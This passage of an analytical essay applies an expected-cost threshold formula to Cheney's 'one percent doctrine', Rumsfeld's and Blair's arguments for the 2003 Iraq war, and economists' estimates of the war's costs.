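Acting on a 1 percent threat is justified only if the harm prevented is at least a hundred times the cost of acting, plus ninety-nine times the extra cost of hitting an innocent target. An action that prevents more harm than it costs, but less than this sum, is justified when the threat is certain but not when its probability is 1 percent. This is true of the strike in the running example, which at 1 percent has an expected cost of about 1.5, compared with 0.2 for waiting.

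Paulos makes the same point with dice. The chance of rolling a 12 with two dice is 1 in 36, or nearly 3 percent, so a gambler who treated a 1 percent chance as a certainty would bet his house on it, whatever the payout. A small bet would be sensible if the payout were more than 35 to 1.

Waldron, in the London Review of Books, applies the rule to torture. Many opponents of torture make an exception for the "ticking bomb", where the police know that a prisoner can tell them how to find a nuclear device in time. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the device exists, the same chance that the prisoner knows where it is if it does, and the same chance that the police could then reach it. The chance that all three hold is about 1.6 percent. Under the rule, someone who accepts torture only in the certain case would also have to accept it here, where it is more than 98 percent likely to be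 useless.

The most extreme rule, that evidence no longer matters to the response, is closer to Suskind's commentary than to Cheney's sentence. In the American Prospect interview, Suskind says the doctrine "separates analysis from action" and makes "mere suspicion" enough for the use of American power. Gordon Ross, a reader, wrote to the London Review of Books that it was really a "Zero Per Cent Doctrine".

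No harm from error, however great, could justify that rule, except in the unusual case where acting would be worthwhile even against an innocent target. The rule also conflicts with the other half of the sentence, which sets a threshold of 1 percent, because somebody has to work out whether a threat has reached that threshold.

Cheney's remark about analysis can be read more charitably. Officials may have been arguing over whether the chance was 5 percent or 50, when either figure was enough to justify questioning the scientists. Cheney would then have been right that the argument could wait. The same reasoning would not justify bombing anyone, because the difference between 5 and 50 percent could decide whether to take a more drastic action.

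### The argument and its premises

The case for treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty depends on four premises:

1. A nuclear attack by terrorists would be so terrible that a 1 percent chance of it outweighs the cost of acting.
2. Officials can tell that the chance is at least 1 percent.
3. Acting would remove the danger without creating another of similar size.
4. The government could respond in the same way to every other threat that reached 1 percent.

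**The size of the harm** is the defenders' strongest argument. The September 11 attacks had just killed nearly 3,000 people, and officials in November feared a second wave. They also had better reason than before to think that al-Qaeda would use a nuclear weapon if it got one. The earlier example assumed a one in fifty chance that a state would use the weapon. If use is nearly certain instead, H is almost fifty times as large. In the running example, raising H from 20 to 1,000 lowers the threshold for a strike from 9 percent to about 0.2 percent, so a 1 percent chance would be more than enough to justify one.

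This defense works for al-Qaeda but does not automatically apply to a government that has a country to lose. Judis reports that, in Suskind's account, Cheney extended the reasoning to Iraq on the grounds that Saddam Hussein might give terrorists a bomb, which adds another uncertain step.

Even in the case of al-Qaeda, Cheney's 1 percent was the chance that scientists were helping the group develop a nuclear weapon, not the chance that a city would be destroyed. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1 percent chance of an explosion means 1,000 expected deaths. If only one in ten such collaborations would lead to an explosion, a 1 percent chance of collaboration means 100 expected deaths. Either figure justifies a major investigation, but not an invasion that kills 20,000 people.

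People easily skip this multiplication because the harm is much easier to picture than its probability. Tenet wrote, in a passage that Dawn quotes, that if al-Qaeda's leaders "manage to set off a mushroom cloud, they will make history". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the resulting mistake probability neglect. People frightened by a vivid outcome pay attention to how bad it would be and hardly notice whether its chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, although the first would justify a hundred times as much expense. One way to catch the mistake is to ask whether one would do the same thing if the probability were a hundred times lower. If so, the probability likely had little effect on the decision.

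Waldron retells an example from Suskind's book. American authorities suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets in digital pictures, and analysts believed they had extracted some. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003, and the public threat level rose from yellow to orange. The pictures turned out to contain very little.

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, argues that governments should rank threats by both their probability and their consequences, which agrees with the formula. According to the preface to his *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, he led the American effort after September 11 to find out whether al-Qaeda had such weapons, so he is defending work that he took part in. In *Proliferation and Terrorism*, he concedes that "the odds are stacked against" terrorists who want a nuclear bomb. But he concludes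 that governments must deny terrorists any possibility of success, "however remote it might seem". This doesn't follow from the formula, because the burden of removing the last remote possibility might outweigh the benefit.

To tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, analysts would need a record of many similar cases, and there are hardly any cases of scientists offering nuclear help to terrorists. The official scale American analysts use today has no term for a chance below 1 percent, since its lowest band, "almost no chance", starts there.

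A defender of the doctrine can point out that uncertainty need not change the expected cost of a threat picked at random, because a true figure as likely to be 0.1 percent as 1.9 percent still averages 1 percent. But governments act on the threats that look worst, and these are more likely to be overestimates. If analysts assess a thousand suspected plots, each with a true probability of 0.1 percent, and overstate one in ten of them tenfold, a hundred will appear to reach 1 percent. A government that acts on those hundred will expect to stop one real plot, but the true expectation is a tenth of a plot. Lowering the threshold is likely to increase the share of cases that reach it only because analysts overestimated them.

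**The danger in acting.** Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and an American raid to seize its scientists might have started a war, or brought down Musharraf and left his arsenal in worse hands. If the raid had carried a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster on the scale of a terrorist bomb, it would not have reduced the total danger, even if it had been certain to eliminate a 1 percent chance of such a bomb.

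Judis suggests that if other countries adopted the doctrine, India and Pakistan could end up in a succession of wars. Gunmen attacked India's parliament a week before the speech in which Bush froze the assets of UTN and of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. Bush described Lashkar-e-Taiba as stateless and accused it of trying to undermine Musharraf. He did not blame the Pakistani government. An Indian government that treated a 1 percent chance of official Pakistani involvement as a certainty would have had grounds to attack a nuclear-armed neighbor.

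Paulos worries that people will misjudge a huge number of threats as reaching 1 percent. He imagines a young man in a bar who gets a hard stare from a stranger, puts the chance that the stranger will shoot him at 1 percent, and shoots first. Judis asks whether Vladimir Putin might secretly want the downfall of the United States and, with an undetected brain tumor, turn to weapons of mass destruction. He writes that this is conceivable, but that diplomacy would break down if governments acted on whatever was conceivable.

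The threats are numerous, and some call for opposite actions. In late 2001 an American official could have put at least a 1 percent chance on Pakistan's intelligence service being complicit with UTN, and at least a 1 percent chance on American pressure causing the collapse of Musharraf's government and the loss of its weapons. The United States should have put heavy pressure on Pakistan if the complicity were certain, but held back if pressure were certain to cause the collapse. It could weigh these possibilities against each other, but it couldn't act as if both were certain.

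Each large response also uses up resources needed for the next one. Waldron observes that the occupation of Iraq left the United States unable to use armed force in support of the doctrine anywhere else.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers had been arguing for years over a similar idea, the precautionary principle, under which regulators should guard against serious harm before the science is settled. The mild form only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, much like the rule that a 1 percent chance justifies some response. The strong form requires regulators to prevent the worst case whatever its probability, which is like treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty.

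Sunstein makes the comparison in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), which Waldron reviews in the London Review of Books. Sunstein classes Cheney's doctrine as one precautionary principle among several and gives most of his attention to climate change. His main objection to the doctrine is that it takes too little account of the harm the response might do. Regulation has the same problem. Strict limits on genetically modified crops may prevent an ecological disaster but may also leave people hungry whom sturdier crops would have fed. Slow testing of a new drug may prevent another thalidomide while patients die of the disease the drug treats. Sunstein calls dangers of this kind "substitute risks". Once regulators count them, the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and not acting each have a worst case and the principle forbids both.

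The precautionary principle suits war less well than drug testing. A cautious regulator usually blocks something new until more is known, and can lift the ban if the fears prove groundless. A government that attacks as a precaution is itself taking an action whose effects are hard to predict and impossible to undo. Someone who applied the environmental version of the principle to a proposed invasion might well ask the government to show that the invasion was safe.

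Waldron accepts much of Sunstein's case for counting the costs of precaution, but objects that Sunstein pays too little attention to who bears them. Sunstein defends the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases, with a calculation that counts only costs and benefits to Americans, though he grants that this may be morally inappropriate when one country harms another. He is also reluctant to stop measuring a loss by what people would pay to avoid it. A poor person can't pay $100,000 to escape a 10 percent chance of death, so by that measure a poor person's life is worth less than $1 million. In a decision about preventive war, the same measure would set a low price on the deaths of Afghan or Pakistani villagers. K and B would then be small, and a 1 percent chance of harm to a rich country could seem to justify attacking a poor one.

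## Burden and standard of proof in the case for the 2003 Iraq war

Cheney made his remark about a 1 percent chance in a closed meeting. Ten months later, on 18 September 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made a related argument publicly and at length when he asked the House Armed Services Committee to support a resolution authorizing force against Iraq. His prepared testimony, which the State Department distributed as *Rumsfeld Seeks Congressional Support for Iraq Resolution* (2002), discusses how much evidence a government should need before it attacks and who should have to supply it. The invasion began six months later. By then, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the British investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, Iraq had dismantled the weapons programs Rumsfeld described.

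Rumsfeld began with the harm that a missed threat could cause. He said the United States could absorb a first attack from its twentieth-century enemies, recover and then win, because they mostly had conventional weapons. An enemy with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons might kill tens of thousands of people at once, so he argued that Americans had to rethink what evidence they required. He considered proof beyond a reasonable doubt right for criminal courts, which aim to protect the accused, but not for a decision meant to protect American lives. Waiting for a "smoking gun" would mean waiting too long, he said, because a gun smokes only after someone has fired it. He also placed the burden on Saddam Hussein to prove that he had disarmed, and said that Saddam could not do so.

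### A long account of the miss

The first step is consistent with the threshold formula. In the running example, raising the harm of a neglected threat from 5 to 20 lowers the action threshold from 33 percent to 9 percent. A government that had underestimated the harm by that much would be right to act on weaker evidence than it had previously required.

Rumsfeld's evidence was mainly about anthrax and botulism toxin, but the harm he described came from smallpox. He told the committee that Iraq had large stocks of the first two, "and possibly smallpox". To show what an Iraqi biological attack could do, he then cited Dark Winter, a Johns Hopkins University exercise in which terrorists released smallpox in three places in the United States. The worst-case estimate was a million dead within two months. Suppose it was 90 percent likely that Iraq had some biological weapon, but only 10 percent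 likely that such an arsenal included smallpox, and 1 percent likely that Iraq would ever release it in America. The expected number of deaths would then be 900. These probabilities are invented, but the calculation needs all three, and leaving out the last two raises the result to 900,000.

Rumsfeld responded to several objections about the expense and risks of war. He acknowledged that a war might be expensive, but said that September 11 had cost New York City as much as $95 billion. He also conceded that an invasion might provoke Saddam to use his chemical weapons, but argued that if this risk deterred the United States, other countries would learn to acquire such weapons too. He considered a long occupation a small burden compared with the risks of not acting.

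War would bring the expense and the occupation whether or not Iraq was armed, so they belong in K. Saddam could use chemical weapons only if he had them, so that risk instead lowers e, the share of the harm that action prevents. Rumsfeld never discussed B, the extra harm if Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. He did mention the burden on one's conscience of being wrong, but he meant being wrong to wait. Leaving out B can change the decision. In the running example, the threshold is 29 percent if B is 5 and about 6 percent if B is zero, so a government that put the probability of the threat at 15 percent would attack only if it left out B.

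Near the end of his remarks, Rumsfeld listed books about attacks that nobody had anticipated, among them *At Dawn We Slept* and *While England Slept*, and said the list was endless. A reader who learned only from these books would conclude that governments go wrong by waiting. A more balanced list would include the German leaders of 1914, who went wrong by acting because they thought they had better fight Russia before it grew too strong.

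### Reasonable doubt and the smoking gun

Rumsfeld was right that the criminal standard doesn't carry over automatically, since a government that fears a nuclear attack may consider it worse to ignore a real threat than to act on a false one, the reverse of how a criminal court ranks the two errors. But he described the standard as protecting the "rights" of dictators. A mistaken war would mostly hurt Iraqi civilians, Iraqi conscripts and the soldiers who had to fight them. These people are in the position of the innocent defendant, and concern for them is a reason to ask for good evidence even if Saddam had no rights.

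Rejecting the highest standard also leaves open which lower one to adopt. Someone could agree that 99 percent certainty was too much to ask and still think 50 percent was about right. Earlier that month, Rumsfeld had told journalists that the government might have to operate on less than perfect evidence, as *Rumsfeld Discusses Iraq Inspections, WMD Capabilities* (2002) reports. In February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council, Rumsfeld said the aim was to convince reasonable people, according to Rhem's *Rumsfeld*, a report for the American Forces Press Service. Neither statement specified whether a 70 percent chance was enough, or 30, or 5.

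The smoking gun argument has the same gap. Rumsfeld offered a choice between acting now and waiting for an explosion, which left out evidence that might turn up in between. President Bush had told the UN that the world might first be completely certain of an Iraqi nuclear weapon when Saddam used one. Certainty about use does have to wait for an attack, but inspectors or spies can establish possession earlier by finding a warhead or a factory filling shells with nerve agent.

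He also said the government had "volumes" of information about Iraq, compared with scraps about the September 11 plot. Much of what he listed was history, including the gassing of Kurds and Iranians, the invasion of Kuwait and the years of deceiving inspectors. That history was a good reason to start with a high prior probability that Iraq had weapons. But it would have been the same whether or not Iraq still had them in 2002, so nobody could count it again as new evidence that it did.

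Rumsfeld's argument from past intelligence failures risks similar double counting. He said that before the 1991 Gulf War, experts thought Iraq was at least five to seven years from a nuclear weapon, but that it turned out to be six months to a year away. If analysts always erred in that direction, raising their estimates of the threat would be sensible. But analysts who remembered 1991 may already have raised them, and a minister who then raised them again would be correcting for the same mistake twice.

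### The burden on Iraq

The burden of proof that Rumsfeld placed on Saddam already existed in UN resolutions, which required Iraq to account for its weapons. The Iraq Inquiry notes that the inspectors' job was to validate Iraqi claims rather than to search for hidden stocks. Iraq had insisted until 1995 that it had no biological weapons, and admitted otherwise only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. That history gave other countries reason to ask for documents.

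When Rumsfeld said "And that he cannot do," he presumably meant that Saddam could not prove he had disarmed because he had not. But a disarmed Iraq could not have proved it either, at least not to someone who believed, as Rumsfeld told the committee, that it was impossible to "spot check" a country of that size. If an armed state and a disarmed one would both fail the test, failing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides almost no evidence that the state is armed.

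When a suspect has to prove a negative, an accuser can read almost any finding as evidence of guilt. In January 2003, UN inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads in a storage area south of Baghdad. A few days later Iraq handed over four more, saying it had forgotten them. The 12 could be evidence of concealment, and so could the four, since Iraq had evidently had them all along. Handing over nothing would have looked like defiance. Iraq's denials did not help it either. Rhem reports that Rumsfeld answered, "And Abraham Lincoln was short," when a reporter asked about Saddam's claim to have no such weapons.

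The British government reasoned in much the same way. The Iraq Inquiry found that accusing Iraq of lying led the government to stress how well Iraq could deceive inspectors and to doubt that the inspectors could find anything.

The laws of probability limit this kind of reasoning. If finding a weapon would raise the probability that Iraq is armed, then searching and finding nothing must lower it, because the estimate before the search is a weighted average of the possible estimates after it. Suppose a government puts the chance at 60 percent and thinks a search would find weapons half the time if there were any. An empty search should lower its estimate to 43 percent. If it thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that a search would succeed only one time in ten, the estimate should still fall, to 57 percent. Believing that Iraq is good at hiding weapons therefore justifies a smaller drop in the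 estimate after an empty search, but not an increase.

The absence of inspectors was weak evidence that Iraq had weapons programs. Iraq had admitted no inspectors since 1998, and Rumsfeld told the committee that "no conclusion is possible" except that it had weapons programs and was accelerating them. But four years without inspections should have widened the range of plausible estimates in both directions.

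Tony Blair, the British prime minister at the time of the invasion, made a more careful argument for shifting the burden of proof when he testified to the Iraq Inquiry in 2010. The Irish Times' *What Blair told the inquiry* quotes him as saying that, given Iraq's record, it would have taken "quite strong evidence the other way" to make him doubt that the program existed. This is arithmetically sound. If a government is initially 90 percent confident that Iraq is armed, it needs evidence about 90 times as probable from a disarmed Iraq as from an armed one before its estimate drops to a threshold of 9 percent.

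The Iraq Inquiry concluded that neither British policymakers nor the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes intelligence assessments for ministers, ever identified and examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. An analyst who considers only one hypothesis cannot work out a likelihood ratio. Obstruction, gaps in the records and empty storage sites all fitted an armed Iraq, but nobody systematically assessed how well they fitted a disarmed one.

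It is also unclear whether Iraq could have avoided war by meeting the burden of proof. Dannheisser (2002) reports in *Rumsfeld Says Issue in Iraq is Disarmament, Not Weapons Inspections* that Representative Tom Allen asked at the September hearing whether the administration would be satisfied by convincing evidence that inspections had made Iraq give up its weapons. "That's a reach," Rumsfeld said, and pointed out that Congress had made regime change American policy. Allen then asked what incentive Saddam had to cooperate if the United States meant to remove him anyway, and Rumsfeld replied that Saddam always had the opportunity to flee.

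In February 2002 Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, told the British government that the US administration was considering an ultimatum on weapons inspectors that would set the bar "so high that Saddam Hussein would be unable to comply".

The burden of proof could have stayed on Iraq without making war the penalty for failing to meet it. For years the penalty had been economic sanctions, which the Security Council could lift if the missing records turned up. Mistaken sanctions do harm, but they are easier to reverse than an invasion, so they require less evidence. Anyone who argues that inconclusive evidence should count against Iraq therefore also has to specify the penalty.

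### Old evidence in a new light

In July 2003, with Saddam out of power and no arsenal found, Rumsfeld told a Senate committee that the coalition had acted because it saw the existing evidence of Iraqi weapons "in a new light" after September 11, not because it had dramatic new evidence, according to PBS NewsHour's *Rumsfeld Defends Pre- and Post-Iraq War Actions* (2003).

Rumsfeld's "new light" could mean a higher probability that Iraq was a threat or a lower threshold for attacking it. The September 11 attacks were about as likely to happen whether or not Iraq had anthrax, so they should barely have changed anyone's estimate of whether it did. They could reasonably have changed the estimate of how much harm a hostile group with such weapons would do. A government that puts the probability of an Iraqi threat at 20 percent and the harm from neglecting a real threat at 5 has a threshold of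 33 percent, so it waits. If it raises its estimate of the harm to 20, its threshold falls to 9 percent and it attacks, although no analyst has learned anything about Iraq. On this reading, Rumsfeld gave a coherent defense of the war, but he also conceded that the evidence was no stronger than it had been when the United States was content to contain Iraq.

Blair made the same defense, telling the Iraq Inquiry that "the crucial thing after Sept. 11 is that the calculus of risk changed" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Tony Blair Iraq inquiry*, 2010). He accepted that the threat from Iraq itself had not changed, but his threshold for acting had dropped a long way. *Blair questions remain after Iraq evidence* (Reynolds, 2010) quotes him as saying that he would stop Saddam "if there was any possibility" that he could develop weapons of mass destruction. Blair also told the Inquiry that "you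 don't take any risks with this issue". Barder (2010), a former British diplomat, complained that Blair had made no serious attempt to weigh the risks. Invading Iraq was also a risk, so Blair had no risk-free option.

How far September 11 should have lowered the threshold for Iraq depends on how likely Iraq was to arm terrorists, not only on what al-Qaeda would do with a weapon. Suppose an armed Iraq would do harm of 5 alone, and a terrorist group with Iraqi weapons would do harm of 200. If there is a 1 percent chance that Iraq would hand them over, the expected harm from a neglected threat is 7, and the threshold falls only from 33 percent to 25. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected harm is 25 and the threshold falls to 7 percent.

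In November 2001 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) judged practical cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda unlikely, because the two mistrusted each other, and found no credible evidence that Iraq had passed weapons technology to terrorists. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that it was reasonable for the government to worry about terrorists acquiring such weapons, but that nothing in the JIC's assessments suggested Iraq itself posed that threat. Baroness Manningham-Buller, who ran the domestic Security Service from 2002 to 2007, told the Inquiry that the idea of Saddam one day bringing terrorists and such weapons together was "a hypothetical theory" that had not concerned her colleagues in the short or medium term.

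The JIC also warned in February 2003 that Iraqi chemical and biological material might reach terrorists, including al-Qaeda, if the regime was about to collapse. An invasion might therefore bring about the event that Blair most feared. He told a parliamentary committee later that year that there was obviously a danger of "provoking the very thing you were trying to avoid", but that he had judged it worse to let the danger grow. Like the risk of provoking a chemical attack, this risk reduces e and so raises the threshold that September 11 was supposed to have lowered.

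Blair (2016) claimed some support from the Iraq Inquiry's report, saying in *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* that it accepts that the calculus of risk changed fundamentally. The report accepts something narrower. It says that the September 11 attacks changed perceptions of how severe and how likely terrorism was, that governments felt a responsibility to act on those perceptions, and that several witnesses called this a change in the calculus of risk. It does not say that the new calculus favored invading Iraq.

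### Certainty in public

American and British leaders spoke confidently about the evidence, although an argument for a low threshold does not require confidence. On 26 August 2002, Cheney told a convention of war veterans that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, and no doubt that he was amassing them to use against America and its allies. The same speech, published by the White House as *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002), made two further claims that he hardly needed if there was no doubt. He called intelligence "an uncertain business" and argued that the risks of inaction were far greater than the risk of action.

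Rumsfeld's testimony has the same mixture. After explaining why nobody should expect perfect evidence, he told the committee that "we do know" Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Mauroni (2016) recounts that nine days earlier Rumsfeld had sent General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a briefing by Myers's own staff on what the United States didn't know about those weapons, with the comment "It is big." The Rumsfeld Papers' *Newly-Declassified Document Released* (2011), on Rumsfeld's own website, quotes the briefing's opening admission that the assessments relied heavily on assumptions and judgment "rather than hard evidence". Myers's staff thought that perhaps 90 percent of what analysts knew about the nuclear program came from analyzing imprecise intelligence, according to Unredacted's *It is big* (2016).

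In London, Blair's description of the JIC's judgments likewise differed from the judgments themselves. The Inquiry's panel, in a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report*, does not question that Blair believed what he said, but finds that he deliberately chose wording based on his own belief rather than on the JIC's conclusions. It also finds that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

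Proponents of the war claimed to have a lot of evidence even though their argument needed little, probably in large part because they were sincerely convinced and said so. The Inquiry describes an "ingrained belief" in government and the intelligence agencies that Iraq had kept some of its weapons.

The governments also had practical reasons not to make the low-threshold argument by itself. A minister who put the chance at 20 percent would have been asking soldiers' families to accept a war that had an 80 percent chance of being a mistake. The argument also applied to too many countries. Rumsfeld named Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria as terrorist states pursuing such weapons, and said North Korea almost certainly had nuclear ones already. Certainty about Iraq helped to explain why it should come first. The British government's lawyers had told it that regime change could not be its objective,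 so it based its case on disarming Iraq, and that case depended on Iraq having weapons.

Officials could also use each argument to deflect criticism of the other. They could answer doubts about the evidence by saying that nobody should wait for proof, and questions about the harm of a mistaken war by saying that there was no doubt about the weapons. Each answer makes sense alone. In the formula, the expected harm of attacking an innocent state is (1 − p)B, which is zero when p is 1. But a government that is certain does not need a low threshold. If it relies on one, it must expect to be wrong often, which gives it especially strong reason to work out how much harm a false alarm would do.

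Claiming certainty also makes B larger. If a government says there is no doubt, goes to war and finds nothing, other countries will discount its next warning. If it had instead announced a one in four chance, they might think it reckless, but they would have learned little about whether to believe its estimates. Kimball writes in *Separating Fact from Bush Administration Fiction About Iraq's Suspected WMD (Again)*, an article for the Arms Control Association, that the Bush administration's claims severely damaged the credibility of the US government and its intelligence agencies.

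### Judging the decision by what officials believed

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of 1,400 people, searched for the weapons and interviewed Saddam and his senior officials. It found no stockpiles. According to Blair, the group also found that Saddam's priority had been to get sanctions lifted, and that he intended to rebuild his programs afterwards.

Mauroni quotes Rumsfeld as saying in 2016 that the president had made the right decision "given the facts he had from the intelligence community". Jack Straw, Blair's foreign secretary, told Parliament in October 2004 that even with hindsight he did not accept that the government had been wrong to act. He still found it hard to believe that any regime would be self-destructive enough to pretend to have forbidden weapons.

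Part of this defense is correct. A government should judge a decision by what it could have known at the time, and a false alarm does not by itself show that the threshold was too low. At a threshold of 9 percent, up to ten of every eleven attacks could be mistakes even if the reasoning behind each one was sound. The empty storage sites in Iraq therefore don't prove that such a policy was wrong.

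However, the belief behind the decision also has to be reasonable. Chilcot, quoted in Fortune (2016), concluded that policy rested on flawed intelligence and assessments: "They were not challenged and they should have been." Kimball notes that some American agencies had dissented from central claims in the October 2002 intelligence estimate. He also objects to the defense's cutoff date for evidence. The estimate used only information from before the inspectors returned in November, and they had carried out more than 760 inspections by the end of February. When the president went to war in March 2003, the available facts included their reports that they had found no evidence of active programs.

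Robin Cook, who resigned from Blair's cabinet on 17 March 2003, read the same information differently. He told Parliament that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of a device that could hit a distant city, though it probably did have biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions. A supporter of the war could have accepted this assessment, because "probably" leaves room for a 20 percent chance that Iraq did have such a device, which is more than twice the 9 percent threshold.

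Cook's other points were harder for such a person to accept because they concerned the harm of leaving Iraq alone. He said Iraq had possessed the toxins and munitions since the 1980s, and that containment had destroyed more weapons than the Gulf War had. If he was right, leaving Iraq alone under inspection would have done much less harm than Blair supposed, and the threshold for war should have been much higher. Debating whether Saddam was lying could not settle that disagreement.

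Blair has since put more weight on what Saddam intended. In his 2016 statement he grants that nobody knows whether Saddam would have rebuilt his arsenal, but asks readers whether they would have wanted to take that risk or eliminate it. Future rearmament is a different threat from the one Cheney and Rumsfeld said they had no doubt about. Its probability depends on whether sanctions would have ended, whether Saddam would then have rearmed, and whether other countries would then have failed to stop him by means short of invasion.

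## The cost of war, the cost of a miss and the value of waiting

Answering Blair's question, whether to live with the risk from Saddam or eliminate it, requires some idea of what each choice would cost. A few economists tried to estimate those costs around the time of the invasion.

### What economists expected

In *The Economic Consequences of a War with Iraq*, published in late 2002, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated what a short, successful war and a long, unlucky one would each cost the United States over the following decade.

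| Billions of dollars | Short, favorable war | Long, unfavorable war |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 50 | 140 |
| Occupation and peacekeeping | 75 | 500 |
| Reconstruction | 30 | 105 |
| Humanitarian aid | 1 | 10 |
| Oil markets | −40 | 778 |
| Wider economy | −17 | 391 |
| **Total** | **99** | **1,924** |

The negative figures are gains, since a quick victory might have made oil cheaper. The fighting accounts for only $90 billion of the $1.8 trillion gap between the two totals. About two-thirds of the gap comes from oil prices and the damage they might do to the economy, and most of the rest from a longer occupation.

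Nordhaus warned that governments tend to underestimate the cost of war. Early in the American Civil War, the Treasury expected the North to spend $240 million, but the North spent about thirteen times as much. In January 2003 Rumsfeld told reporters that the White House budget office put the cost of a war with Iraq at under $50 billion. Nordhaus's estimate was $50 billion for the fighting alone, if everything went well.

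Three economists at the University of Chicago, Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, compared the war with the alternative of containing Iraq. Containment meant keeping ships, aircraft and troops near Iraq for as long as its government remained hostile. In a paper written just before the invasion, they put this at up to $19 billion a year. They assumed a 3 percent chance each year that the regime would turn benign, and a real interest rate of 2 percent, so each year's spending counts for about 5 percent less than the year before. The total is then roughly

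19 / (0.03 + 0.02) = $380 billion

Their lower estimate was $258 billion. They expected the war to cost $125 billion, so it looked like much the cheaper policy.

The result depends heavily on the 3 percent figure. At that rate, containment would last another 33 years on average. Saddam would have been 98 by then, so using it means assuming that a hostile successor was likely. At 10 percent a year, containment would cost about $158 billion, not far above the paper's estimate for the war.

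*War in Iraq versus Containment*, the March 2006 revision of the work, raised the estimated cost of the war to between $410 billion and $630 billion. Even the lower figure exceeds the highest 2003 estimate for containment. But the revision also counted the dangers of leaving Saddam in power, including terrorism, which could raise the cost of containment to about $700 billion. With those included, the paper suggested that the war might still have been worth it.

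That conclusion depends heavily on how much added danger one assumes. *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, calls the paper serious work but doubts its assumption that a Saddam-led Iraq would raise the annual chance of a major terrorist attack by 4 percentage points. At the same 5 percent discount rate, 4 points a year adds up to 0.8 of an extra attack. If each attack cost $95 billion, the highest figure Rumsfeld gave for New York's losses on September 11, the assumption would add $76 billion to the cost of containment. At 0.4 points a year, which nobody had the data to distinguish from 4, it would add less than $8 billion.

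### What the war cost

*Blood and Treasure*, a paper from the Costs of War project at Brown University, estimates that the United States spent about $1.79 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria between 2003 and 2023, or $2.89 trillion including veterans' care through 2050.

These figures cover government spending and leave out the effect on oil prices and the wider economy, so they are comparable only with the first four rows of Nordhaus's table. Those rows add up to $156 billion in the favorable case and $755 billion in the unfavorable one. Spending to 2023 was more than twice the unfavorable total. Some of the difference comes from inflation and some from the campaign against the Islamic State, which began in 2014 and extended into Syria. His table has no category for veterans' care, which comes to over a trillion dollars.

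The project estimates that war violence killed between 550,000 and 580,000 people in Iraq and Syria over the twenty years, and that several times as many may have died of indirect causes such as preventable disease. More than 7 million Iraqis and Syrians are refugees. Many of these losses resulted from the Syrian civil war, which might well have happened without the invasion of Iraq. For Iraq alone, the project counts roughly 280,000 to 315,000 violent deaths through March 2023.

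Costs of War's latest totals, in *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), cover all the wars that followed September 11, including those in Afghanistan and Yemen. They are more than $8 trillion in spending, 905,000 to 940,000 people killed by violence, and at least 4.5 million deaths including indirect ones. The last figure is much less certain than the others.

Savell (2026), who directs the project, concludes in *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* that wars always cost far more than leaders say at the outset. She applies this to the war with Iran, which the Trump administration said would be quick and fairly cheap, and cites an estimate that it would cost over $1 trillion even if it ended at once. The Gulf War of 1991 is an exception, since allies repaid most of what the United States spent. But if initial estimates are usually too low, a government should raise its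 own before it calculates a threshold. In the running example, quadrupling K, the cost of acting, raises the threshold from 9 percent to 27 percent.

### How far the threshold moves

The running example has no currency, but one can be supplied. Let K = 1 stand for the $125 billion that Davis, Murphy and Topel expected the war to cost. A neglected threat, at 20, then does $2.5 trillion of harm. With B at 0.5 and action preventing 80 percent of the harm, the threshold for each estimate of the war's cost is as follows:

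| Estimate | Cost ($ billions) | K | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld, January 2003 | 50 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Nordhaus, favorable war | 99 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Davis, Murphy and Topel, 2003 | 125 | 1.0 | 9% |
| Davis, Murphy and Topel, 2006, low | 410 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Davis, Murphy and Topel, 2006, high | 630 | 5.0 | 34% |
| *Blood and Treasure*, spending to 2023 | 1,790 | 14.3 | 90% |
| Nordhaus, unfavorable war | 1,924 | 15.4 | 96% |
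| *Blood and Treasure*, with veterans' care | 2,890 | 23.1 | none |

In the last row the war costs more than the harm it could prevent, so no probability would justify it. The estimates don't all count the same things, and the later ones include inflation. Halving the last figure to allow for this, and for the fighting in Syria, still leaves a threshold of 73 percent.

The 2003 decision can be judged without the costs known by 2023, because Nordhaus had published both of his cost estimates before the invasion. They give thresholds of 8 percent and 96 percent. Someone who thought there was a one in four chance of the more expensive war should have expected a cost of about $555 billion, which gives a threshold of 30 percent. Governments spent months arguing over how likely it was that Iraq had weapons. Uncertainty about the war's cost got much less attention, though it mattered at least as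 much to the decision.

The better objection is that $2.5 trillion may be too low for the harm of a neglected threat. With the full cost of $2.89 trillion, the threshold drops to 50 percent if that harm is about $7.3 trillion. A nuclear attack on a large city might do that much damage, but the average harm across all the futures in which Saddam kept some chemical shells would be far lower.

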